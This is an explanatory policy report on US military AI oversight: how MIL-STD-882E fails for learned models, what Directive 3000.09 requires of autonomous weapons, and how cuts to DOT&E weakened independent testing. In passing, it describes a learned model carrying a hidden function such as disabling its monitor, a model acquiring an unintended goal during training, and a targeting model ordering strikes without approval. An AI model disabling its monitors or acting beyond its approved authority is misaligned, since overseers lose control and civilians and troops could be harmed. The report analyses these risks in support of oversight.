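In ordinary software, design analysis shows how each part meets its requirements, but engineers can't point to the part of a learned model that meets, for example, the requirement to spare friendly troops. They can instead review how developers made the model, including the training examples and the scoring. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) lists causes of accidents that this review might catch, such as mislabeled data, missing rare cases and training toward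 the wrong measure of success. A buyer can do the review only if the developer shares its records, while a ministry that trained its own model would already have them.

Code analysis has almost nothing to examine in a learned model. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives detailed instructions for analyzing ordinary software. Engineers trace each safety requirement to the hazard it addresses, the part of the design that meets it and the finished software, and they examine the code of the most critical functions. LDRA, which sells code-analysis tools, explains that the tracing also runs backward, from each piece of code to the requirement behind it. This can reveal a function nobody asked for. A learned model might also have an unwanted function, such as disabling its monitor, but analysts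 can't trace it backward from the weights, because it didn't come from a requirement and no readable instruction carries it out.

The usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised the code also fails for a neural network. For the most critical software, testers try to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program releases a strike only when an officer has approved it and no friendly unit is near, three tests are enough, one in which both conditions hold and two in which only one of them fails. A network's code contains few decisions of this kind. A single question can run nearly all of it, so testers could report almost complete coverage and still have little idea how the model would answer the next question.

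Testers also cannot try every input. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that this is possible in theory for some learned systems, but takes so much computing time that it is almost impossible even for small ones. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Safety testing is still useful, because testers can present dangerous situations and record what the model does, although good results may not carry over to situations they did not think of. Retesting a learned model takes more work than retesting ordinary code. When programmers change ordinary code, they can trace which parts the change affects and concentrate on those, but retraining can shift every weight in a network, so any earlier test result may no longer hold. LDRA's summary of the Pentagon's software safety handbook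 recommends that safety, not budget or schedule, determine how much a program retests. For a commercial model that its maker replaces every few months, following that advice could mean repeating all the tests several times a year.

A program therefore could not honestly claim to have completed the tasks for a model with an index of 1. It would have to record a High risk, and the acquisition executive would have to accept it. This seems right for a machine that can kill people and that nobody can fully analyze.

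The 2018 guide, however, lets the buyer and the developer tailor the list of tasks if both approve, so they could replace code analysis with something a model can pass. An appendix to 882E advises that tailored tasks be at least as demanding as the originals, but the appendix isn't binding.

The program can also lower the model's control category, as Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend. They conclude that a program probably can't complete all the tasks required for an AI function with an index of 1, and that it should add a human or conventional software as a check until the function reaches category 3. The index then becomes 2, which does not require code analysis. The system is safer and easier to certify if the checks are real. But if the officer approves the model's outputs without examining them, the change makes matters worse, because the program no longer has to do the code analysis that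 would have exposed how little it knows about the model.

### Attempts to fill the gap

Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote in 2021 that no guidance existed on safety analysis for AI functions. In their account of who is affected, safety engineers know that an AI system matters to safety but have no tasks to apply to it, the program manager is under pressure and accepts the risk, and the service member who uses the system assumes it is safe.

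The team designed a fictional program to work out what guidance might look like. In it, two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. A neural network trained largely on synthetic images recognizes the recipient from the side. Other learned functions plan the routes and coordinate the robots so that they arrive together.

The exercise produced six recommendations. Engineers should identify which safety functions use AI, ask whether each one needs it, and justify any function that operates without a check. They should also record its hazards in much the same format as other software hazards, examine how corrupted inputs could mislead it, and ask how well its training data represent real conditions. This moves attention from the code to the data, where many of a learned system's faults originate. But the recommendations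 are mostly questions, without criteria for an acceptable answer. One is "How much training data is really enough?", which the paper does not answer. The team was still building its test environment, so the paper offers no evidence that the questions prevent accidents.

In later Navy work, Nagy (2022) presented fourteen rigor tasks for AI in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*. Green explains that the tasks cover five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. How many tasks a program performs depends on the confidence it needs. Each task again consists of questions or points for developers to consider.

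Revision of the standard has been slow. In January 2021, Air Force Materiel Command, which maintains 882E, drafted a new edition, 882F. According to the cover letter, as quoted by Green, software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always responds to the same input in the same way, and the existing guidance on machine learning was "woefully lacking". The draft defined some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality index was unfinished.

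The following month, according to Hales, Pentagon standards officials decided to set up the working group on the standard's future. The September 2023 change on civilian harm added no guidance on AI. A few weeks later, Green told a defense industry conference that 882E still had none and was under revision.

In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army office that certifies aviation equipment as safe, Mutuel (2024) judged that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. The office still expected to receive AI systems for approval, including some that make decisions a human can override. It had therefore begun to rewrite its own software safety regulation, including the rules for control categories and levels of rigor, while the AI portion of 882F was pending.

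Mutuel also recommends STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe control actions, as a supplement. STPA suits a learned model better than code analysis does, because analysts can use it without knowing how the model's weights produce its recommendations. They can ask, for example, what would happen if the model recommended a strike based on an outdated map. The Army office found missing interfaces and generated new test cases when it tried STPA on future aircraft. But analysts can't use STPA to determine how often a model will make a particular mistake, and Mutuel calls such analyses a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

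The Pentagon has meanwhile been teaching a method that is not in its standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an introductory online course for safety engineers that covers large language models, a criticality index for AI functions and the evidence that a program has completed its AI rigor tasks. In October 2024, most of a more advanced course was still in development, and officials had not yet decided whether to revise the standard.

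Later guidance has come from outside the standard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, not rating hazards or accepting risks. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon and the research organization MITRE, proposed a framework for military AI in which a program states what must be true of a system and supports each claim with evidence. This could suit a learned model because the evidence need not come from readable code, but it is a proposal and does not replace the tasks in 882E.

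The new edition had apparently not appeared by December 2026. GlobalSpec and the Pentagon purchasing reference site AcqNotes both list the September 2023 change as the latest version. The U.S. Air Force, which would publish any replacement, still cited 882E in its May 2026 test-center rules. So a program that rates a language model under the standard still uses the 2012 software tables.

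## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and which AI systems does it reach?

A program that completes every step of MIL-STD-882 may still need further permission under Directive 3000.09 if its weapon can choose what to attack. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. That standard has no tasks for learned models, so the directive has the same gap.

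### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

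A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not.

That boundary can be unclear in combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay from July 2026, describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or have begun selecting targets themselves.

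Classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The same essay cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, although operators have made the final decision in practice. Such a drone can count as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only with an operator making that decision. Commanders need specific approval to use it as an autonomous weapon, but the hardware would not stop them from doing so without approval.

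### Judgment without a human in the loop

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The term is flexible, according to a 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), because the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

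The human judgment that the directive requires can come entirely before launch. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive deliberately does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target by computer vision after launch and cannot be called back. He thinks it would satisfy the rule if a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile, because accountable people would have decided to use that weapon in that place. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight, because ground combat presents more varied situations and targets.

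The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, but officials don't always describe it that way. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be a fair description of current practice, but a later commander could drop the practice without breaking the rule.

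Flexibility makes sense because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and its use. There isn't time for a person to approve each shot when a gun is defending a ship from a dozen missiles, but a person probably should approve each shot by a weapon targeting people in a town. The drawback is that reviewers have no minimum level of human judgment to hold a program to.

### Testing, limits and the ability to stop

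The directive's technical requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a program takes. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, for example by using decoys or jamming. They must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when a system's parts work together or meet a new situation.

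A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone 30 minutes to attack radars in one valley. If the only remaining radar moves into the next valley, the drone must break off or request operator input. If jamming has also cut the radio link, it must break off. Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

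The directive defines failure broadly, including coding errors, human mistakes, enemy hacking and surprises on the battlefield. Programs must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the directive doesn't quantify those levels.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, the program must test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The operational test office can also order tests of each new or revised "operating state", a description of what the system is doing at a given moment. A simple weapon might have states for searching, tracking and firing, and a table showing which state can follow which. If an update let the weapon go straight from searching to firing, the table would change, and the office might require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

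This scheme suits ordinary software better than a learned model. Retraining could make a drone mistake ambulances for radar trucks without adding a state or changing the table. The Congressional Research Service sensibly reads the rule as covering changes that result from machine learning, but someone must first notice that the behavior has changed. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data. This helps them correct faults, but each correction also needs testing.

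Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. The principles require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", testing within those uses, and a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

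### The senior review

A program first works out whether its weapon needs the review. Four kinds are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
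4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer.

The second exemption covers the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive for a person to track.

The 2023 revision added the third exemption, which is looser in that it doesn't require a sudden or massed attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. A supply robot with an autonomous cannon could wander near enemy tanks and fire on them, and the tanks would count as materiel even with people inside.

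Any other autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval, and all three officials must agree each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
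| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and procedures allow for it |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that unintended behavior can be corrected quickly |
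| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also check that the design keeps attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A working group supports them, with representatives from the policy, engineering, legal, AI and testing offices, among others. The group can also advise a program on whether its weapon needs the review, but only if the program's parent organization asks.

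Formal development starts fairly late. For a major program it begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering of a product, and for other programs it begins after the preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore research, build and try out prototypes without senior approval, although the directive's design standards still apply at that stage. The definition of fielding is stricter and includes any operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by labeling a weapon it uses in combat a prototype.

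An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The directive sets no threshold for how much change is too much. If officials approved a drone to attack one type of radar in deserts, retraining it to attack trucks as well would clearly need new reviews, but retraining it on better images of the same radars probably would not, even if every weight in its network changed. A broadly worded first approval would allow many later changes without new reviews.

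The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who sign at either stage can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. A waiver removes the two rounds of approval, but the requirements for testing, human judgment and an ordinary legal review are in other parts of the directive and remain in force. A weapon that gets a waiver should therefore still be tested, but no one at the top of the Pentagon would have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

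Congress has since passed a law, quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that requires the defense secretary to report a waiver to Congress within 30 days. The report must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

### What is known of its use

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed the senior review. Either no program had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

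Several innocent explanations are plausible. The exemptions cover older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx, and the most advanced autonomous aircraft and ships were still experimental in early 2023. Horowitz adds that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. Some of them may have avoided proposing such weapons for that reason. If so, this mistaken belief restrained the military more than the review did.

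Officials have disclosed less since then. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department was always discussing different systems with their developers, but that "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems". The Pentagon must now send Congress a yearly report, first due by December 31, 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the report must include every lethal autonomous weapon approved under the directive, every waiver, the dates of both, and the systems still under review. No copy appears to be public.

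Outsiders therefore know that nobody used the full review in its first decade, but not whether anyone has used it since. They cannot tell whether the officials would reject a bad weapon, send it back for more tests or approve whatever reached them. People can at least judge the safety standard against a public history of accidents.

### Which AI systems it covers

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. Applied to four kinds of AI system, its rules give these results:

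| System | Do the testing rules apply? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Same drone, intended to attack only radars that an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Model inside a weapon system that proposes targets for an officer to select | Yes | No |
| Same model in separate office software | Probably not | Probably not |
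| Cyber agent that breaks into enemy networks | No | No |
| Frontier model still in training | No | No |

Directive 3000.09 was written with weapons like armed drones in mind, and its questions make sense for them. Officials can ask what a drone may attack, where, for how long, and how an operator would stop it. The weak point is that the service developing the drone initially decides whether it is semi-autonomous. The service should document that decision before development and again before fielding, so an auditor could check it later.

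The language model from the army headquarters recommends artillery targets for an officer to approve. The directive lists finding, ranking and suggesting targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If the model is part of the artillery's control system, it needs realistic testing but no senior review. If the army treats it as office software that produces a target list, the directive may not apply.

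882E puts a model in a more demanding category when people approve its output without really checking it. The directive has no comparable rule, so an officer who approves 240 recommendations after checking 48 still counts as having selected all 240 targets. A strict reviewer might object that this isn't an appropriate level of judgment, but the objection would have to come from someone below the senior officials, who don't review semi-autonomous weapons.

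A wrong target list can do as much harm as a faulty weapon. NOTUS reports that American forces in Iran mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The forces were using Anthropic's Claude in the campaign, though NOTUS does not establish that Claude proposed the school. Most bomb tests would not catch a targeting error like this, because the bomb can still hit exactly the building an officer selected.

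If the headquarters lets the model order strikes without approval, the model and the guns together select and attack targets. The directive defines such a system as an autonomous weapon, so it should go to senior review. The army might disagree if it regarded each gun as the weapon and the model as a separate program.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover an AI agent that shuts down an enemy power station through its computers, though a drone that bombs the same station may need the review the directive requires. The exclusion of cyber systems dates from 2012. A Pentagon official said in January 2023 that other policies govern these systems (DefenseScoop, 2023), but the agent would not automatically face the directive's limits on time and area. Those limits would be useful for software that can spread from one network to another.

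**A general-purpose frontier model in training** has no target and is not a weapon system, even if a defense ministry owns it. The directive would apply once somebody built the finished model into a weapon, and the senior officials would then review that weapon. They would have grounds to ask how developers trained the model, because the ethical principles call for auditable data and an understanding of the development process. By then, the model might already be writing code or planning supplies for thousands of other users.

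The dangers during training also differ from those the review covers. A model can acquire an unintended goal without being part of any weapon. The review's criteria, such as limits on the area of an attack, would not help an official decide whether to start or stop a training run.

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply more broadly than the directive, because the Pentagon adopted them for all its AI. A defense-run project building a general-purpose model would have trouble meeting their requirement for explicit, well-defined uses, since people build such models to find uses for them later. A ministry could borrow the structure of the directive's senior review, requiring officials outside the project to give one approval before a large training run and another before release, but it would have to write nearly all the criteria itself.

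### The order to rewrite it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Previously the Pentagon had to reissue, revise or cancel it only once a decade. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider AI policy. That policy calls for reliable, controllable AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The memo does not specify which parts of the directive should change.

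Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. This risk is a good reason to test against adaptive opponents, which the 2023 text already requires. Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, an area where the current rules are weaker.

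Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he favored a law to protect the human role in decisions about force. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

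The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December 2026, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they could learn of a new version before the public does.

The Pentagon is reorganizing the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, with some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the services, the special operations command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command developed its own weapons, the Pentagon would probably have to revise the directive to include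 it.

Two proposals for the rewrite focus on definitions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile when the important choices are moving into the software that commands it. This software can combine sensor reports, assign targets and decide when to strike. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

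This would settle the case of the headquarters model that orders strikes by itself, but not clearly the case of the officer who approves everything, because a human still formally intervenes. CSIS also describes the result more broadly, as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That could include the target-proposing model and perhaps the cyber agent, but also a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The Pentagon would need to choose between the two versions, and the narrower one is much easier to apply.

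An essay in Just Security proposes a smaller update than the CSIS definition. It would have the Pentagon clarify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, which would help with the scattered tanks, and where the directive places AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. These changes deal more directly with systems in which a human still gives the order. Neither proposal would extend the directive to the training of a general-purpose model, since both concern software that helps direct force.

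## What do independent weapons testers do, and how independent are they now?

Senior reviews of autonomous weapons take place out of public view. Congress set up the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to work more openly. The office has no power to stop a weapon, so most of its influence comes from its reports.

### Why Congress wanted outside testers

The services already had their own testers in 1983. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the deputy defense secretary told the services to put testing under commands independent of a weapon's developers. But each command reported to the chief of staff of the service that wanted the weapon.

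Two weapons failures helped persuade Congress that existing testing was not enough. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, names the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, which had failed embarrassingly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the new office, DOT&E.

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-guided guns on a tank hull, meant to protect Army units from aircraft. The program continued after the 1983 vote until Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, following more poor test results. As is still the case, testers provided the evidence but the secretary made the decision.

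In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley troop carrier, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle to see how it and its crew would fare.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental tests check a system against its specification, usually under controlled conditions. To test a chemical weapons detector, engineers might release a measured amount of nerve agent in a sealed chamber and time the alarm. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers wearing thick gloves might carry the detector across a training range, near diesel exhaust. A detector that passed in the chamber could fail on the range if it gave so many false alarms that the soldiers switched it off.

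*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". It is meant to determine whether weapons, equipment or munitions are effective and suitable for "typical military users". A system is effective if its users can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and practical to maintain and learn. The office also judges whether a system would survive attack, including by hackers.

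Developmental and operational testing have traditionally been separate phases for aircraft. According to the National Academies, an aircraft moves to operational testing once it passes its developmental tests, and returns to the developmental phase if it fails operational testing. The law lets the office advise on developmental testing but not take responsibility for it.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for measures to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Faults cost less to fix if testers join a program early, but testers who help shape a design may become attached to it and judge it less strictly.

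### One detector's path through the office

The Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a portable device that warns troops of chemical weapons, went through most of the office's process. The office put it on its oversight list in July 2018. A program can be listed because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or the critical combat capability it provides. The detector was in a low-cost category, so its cost alone would not have put it there.

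The office published an early assessment in April 2023 and approved the program's master test plan that June, in time for the decision to start low-rate production. By law, operational testing of a major program can't begin until the director approves the plan and its funding in writing. This approval is the office's strongest formal power, though it rarely refuses. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one, and it also rejected one master plan. In both cases the program lacked the resources to check that its simulations were realistic.

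Several services finished joint testing of the detector in August 2024, and the office observed all the tests. By law, it can send observers and see any Pentagon records it considers necessary. For major programs, the contractor's employees cannot take part in the required tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat. Computer simulations alone also don't meet the legal requirement for initial operational testing.

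After the tests, the program office changed the software to improve detection and reduce false alarms, and added a heat sink to limit overheating. These changes needed retesting. In July 2025, before the retests were finished, the office removed the detector from its list, saying that development had stabilized. The office did not yet have the evidence for an accurate evaluation, and the decision on full-rate production was about eight months away.

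The F-35 fighter is an example of the last step. DOT&E finished its report on the aircraft's initial operational tests in early 2024, after several years of testing. The office says its director shared the results with Pentagon leaders and the congressional defense committees, and that the results informed the decision on full-rate production.

### A report but no veto

At the end of operational testing, the director must submit a report giving an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The secretary may attach comments, but Congress must receive the report exactly as the secretary received it. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the congressional defense committees have the report.

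Even if the director reports that a weapon does not work, the secretary can order full production the next day. The Pentagon can also start using a system before the report exists, in which case the director must submit it "as soon as practicable" afterward.

The office was still willing to criticize weapons in fiscal 2025, when it judged 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable. About half had passed on each measure over the previous nine years, but the 2025 samples are too small to show that weapons are getting worse.

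With software, test results can come too late to affect the first release. The Pentagon began installing a billing module for its electronic health records in September 2022, and testers evaluated it in fiscal 2023. Their report, published in February 2025, found that the module did not work for the whole billing process and was hard to use. By then the records system had been running at every major military hospital and clinic for almost a year. The program office had already fixed several of the problems, so the tests were useful, but they had not protected the first users.

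Because the office has no veto, it depends on others to act on its findings. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) that when the annual report comes out, "the press picks it up, Congress pays attention to it", and this gives the services a reason to test properly.

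In an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees wrote that all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the testing office's website by July 31. The law requires the testing office's director to give Congress an unclassified version. It does not expressly require the Pentagon to keep one online, although the lawmakers argue that Congress always intended the public to see it.

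### The cuts of May 2025

By law, the director can take concerns to the secretary without anyone's approval, and a president who fires the director must tell Congress why. But the office is part of the secretary's department, and the secretary has a great deal of control over its staff and money.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times, his memo said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also ordered contractor support to end within seven days and replaced the acting director. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to the role Congress had intended and place more trust in the services.

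Most of the savings must have come from contracts. Even if each civilian post cost $250,000 a year, cutting 96 of them would save only $24 million. The 100 to 200 contractors included specialists from nonprofit research centers who helped design tests and analyze the results.

Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". He suspected, without offering direct evidence, that the motive was to rush out programs such as the Golden Dome missile defense system: "No testers, no failures." LaPlante objected that the Air Force's own test center might lack the influence to get a problem fixed. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

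Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon's case. He said the office's scope had grown and that scaling it back might make sense, because its work, though valuable, was also burdensome. Zacharias himself acknowledged that the office did many things the law did not list, such as promoting new testing technology. The office could probably drop some of its work, but that doesn't show it could do its legal duties with 30 civilians.

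### What the auditors found

From January to June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reorganization. The authorized civilian posts listed by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The later increase suggests that 30 was too few even for the reduced mission.

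Press reports give other totals because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) starts from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. GAO's table has 37 fewer posts, probably because it leaves out units that the reorganization abolished. The figure of 94 in early news stories came from a defense official and counts people, including military staff.

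| What is counted | Before | After the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in the units GAO's table lists | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| All authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |

None of these counts includes the contractors.

The action officers the auditors interviewed, who follow individual weapons, had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and defenses against it. The office also lost senior deputies whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped them in arguments with the services. Lower-ranking staff added the deputies' duties to their own.

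When the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, the office's staff lost access to test data for about two months, because an outside research center managed the data. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

The action officers warned that troops could receive weapons with what GAO called "undocumented operational shortfalls". The audit did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, since the people who might have documented the fault have left.

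The oversight list shrank too. It had ranged from 237 to 266 programs between fiscal 2021 and 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts may have contributed, but some programs had also finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. A merger shortens the list without necessarily reducing testing, so the drop of 92 somewhat overstates the loss of oversight.

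POGO, which counts only programs listed for operational testing, found that the number fell from 251 to 152 between May and July 2025. One of the dropped programs includes the XM7, the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family. Congress created the testing office partly because of the M16's failures.

Congress responded in the defense act of December 2025. The secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its legal duties and must fund help from outside research centers, according to the current law as reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The act does not define "enough." Congress also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

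### Would an AI effort come under the office?

Whether the rules on independent testing apply to an AI system depends on how the Pentagon obtains it. The ban on going beyond low-rate production before initial operational tests are complete covers major weapon systems, some of their large components and parts of the missile defense system. The rules on approving test plans and reporting to Congress are broader and cover every major acquisition program, including any that the director of operational test and evaluation designates as major. An AI model for planning or office work might count as "equipment" even though it isn't a weapon, so a determined director could bring it under these broader rules.

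Section 218 of the December 2025 act, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, takes away much of that power for software. It creates an alternative test pathway for programs the secretary chooses and for programs "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after December 18, 2025. Programs on this pathway are exempt from initial operational testing, and the office cannot require them to get its approval before a test.

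Under this pathway, the services plan the testing and collect data throughout a system's life. For programs it lists, the office can see all the raw test data the services hold, judge whether the testing is good enough and report the risks to Congress. Continuous evaluation makes more sense than one large test for an AI model that its maker replaces every few months. A production decision is also a poor checkpoint for software, because a model can be copied to a million users without being manufactured. But the office loses the power to require a better test in advance.

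The Pentagon can also develop AI through the middle tier of acquisition, a route for building or fielding prototypes quickly, normally within five years. It is outside the office's formal mandate, although the office can choose to list a program for oversight. In February 2026 the office listed 15 of about 110 such efforts, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Action officers told the auditors they worried that the services could use the route to avoid testing. GAO reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon was using the route more.

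Commercial services get little testing in practice. The testing office monitors the Pentagon's cloud-based office software, which is a commercial product like the models on GenAI.mil. In fiscal 2025, the only operationally realistic test of these software projects was one cybersecurity assessment, which the testing office was too short of staff to observe. Many of the projects had no overall test strategy, and the agency running them had not paid for several of the tests.

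| How the Pentagon obtains the AI | Must the office approve the test plan? | The office's role |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a major weapon, under the ordinary rules | Yes | Observes tests and reports before full production |
| New software program under Section 218 | No | Reviews test data if it lists the program |
| Rapid prototype | Only if the director designates it as major | Often none, since few are on the list |
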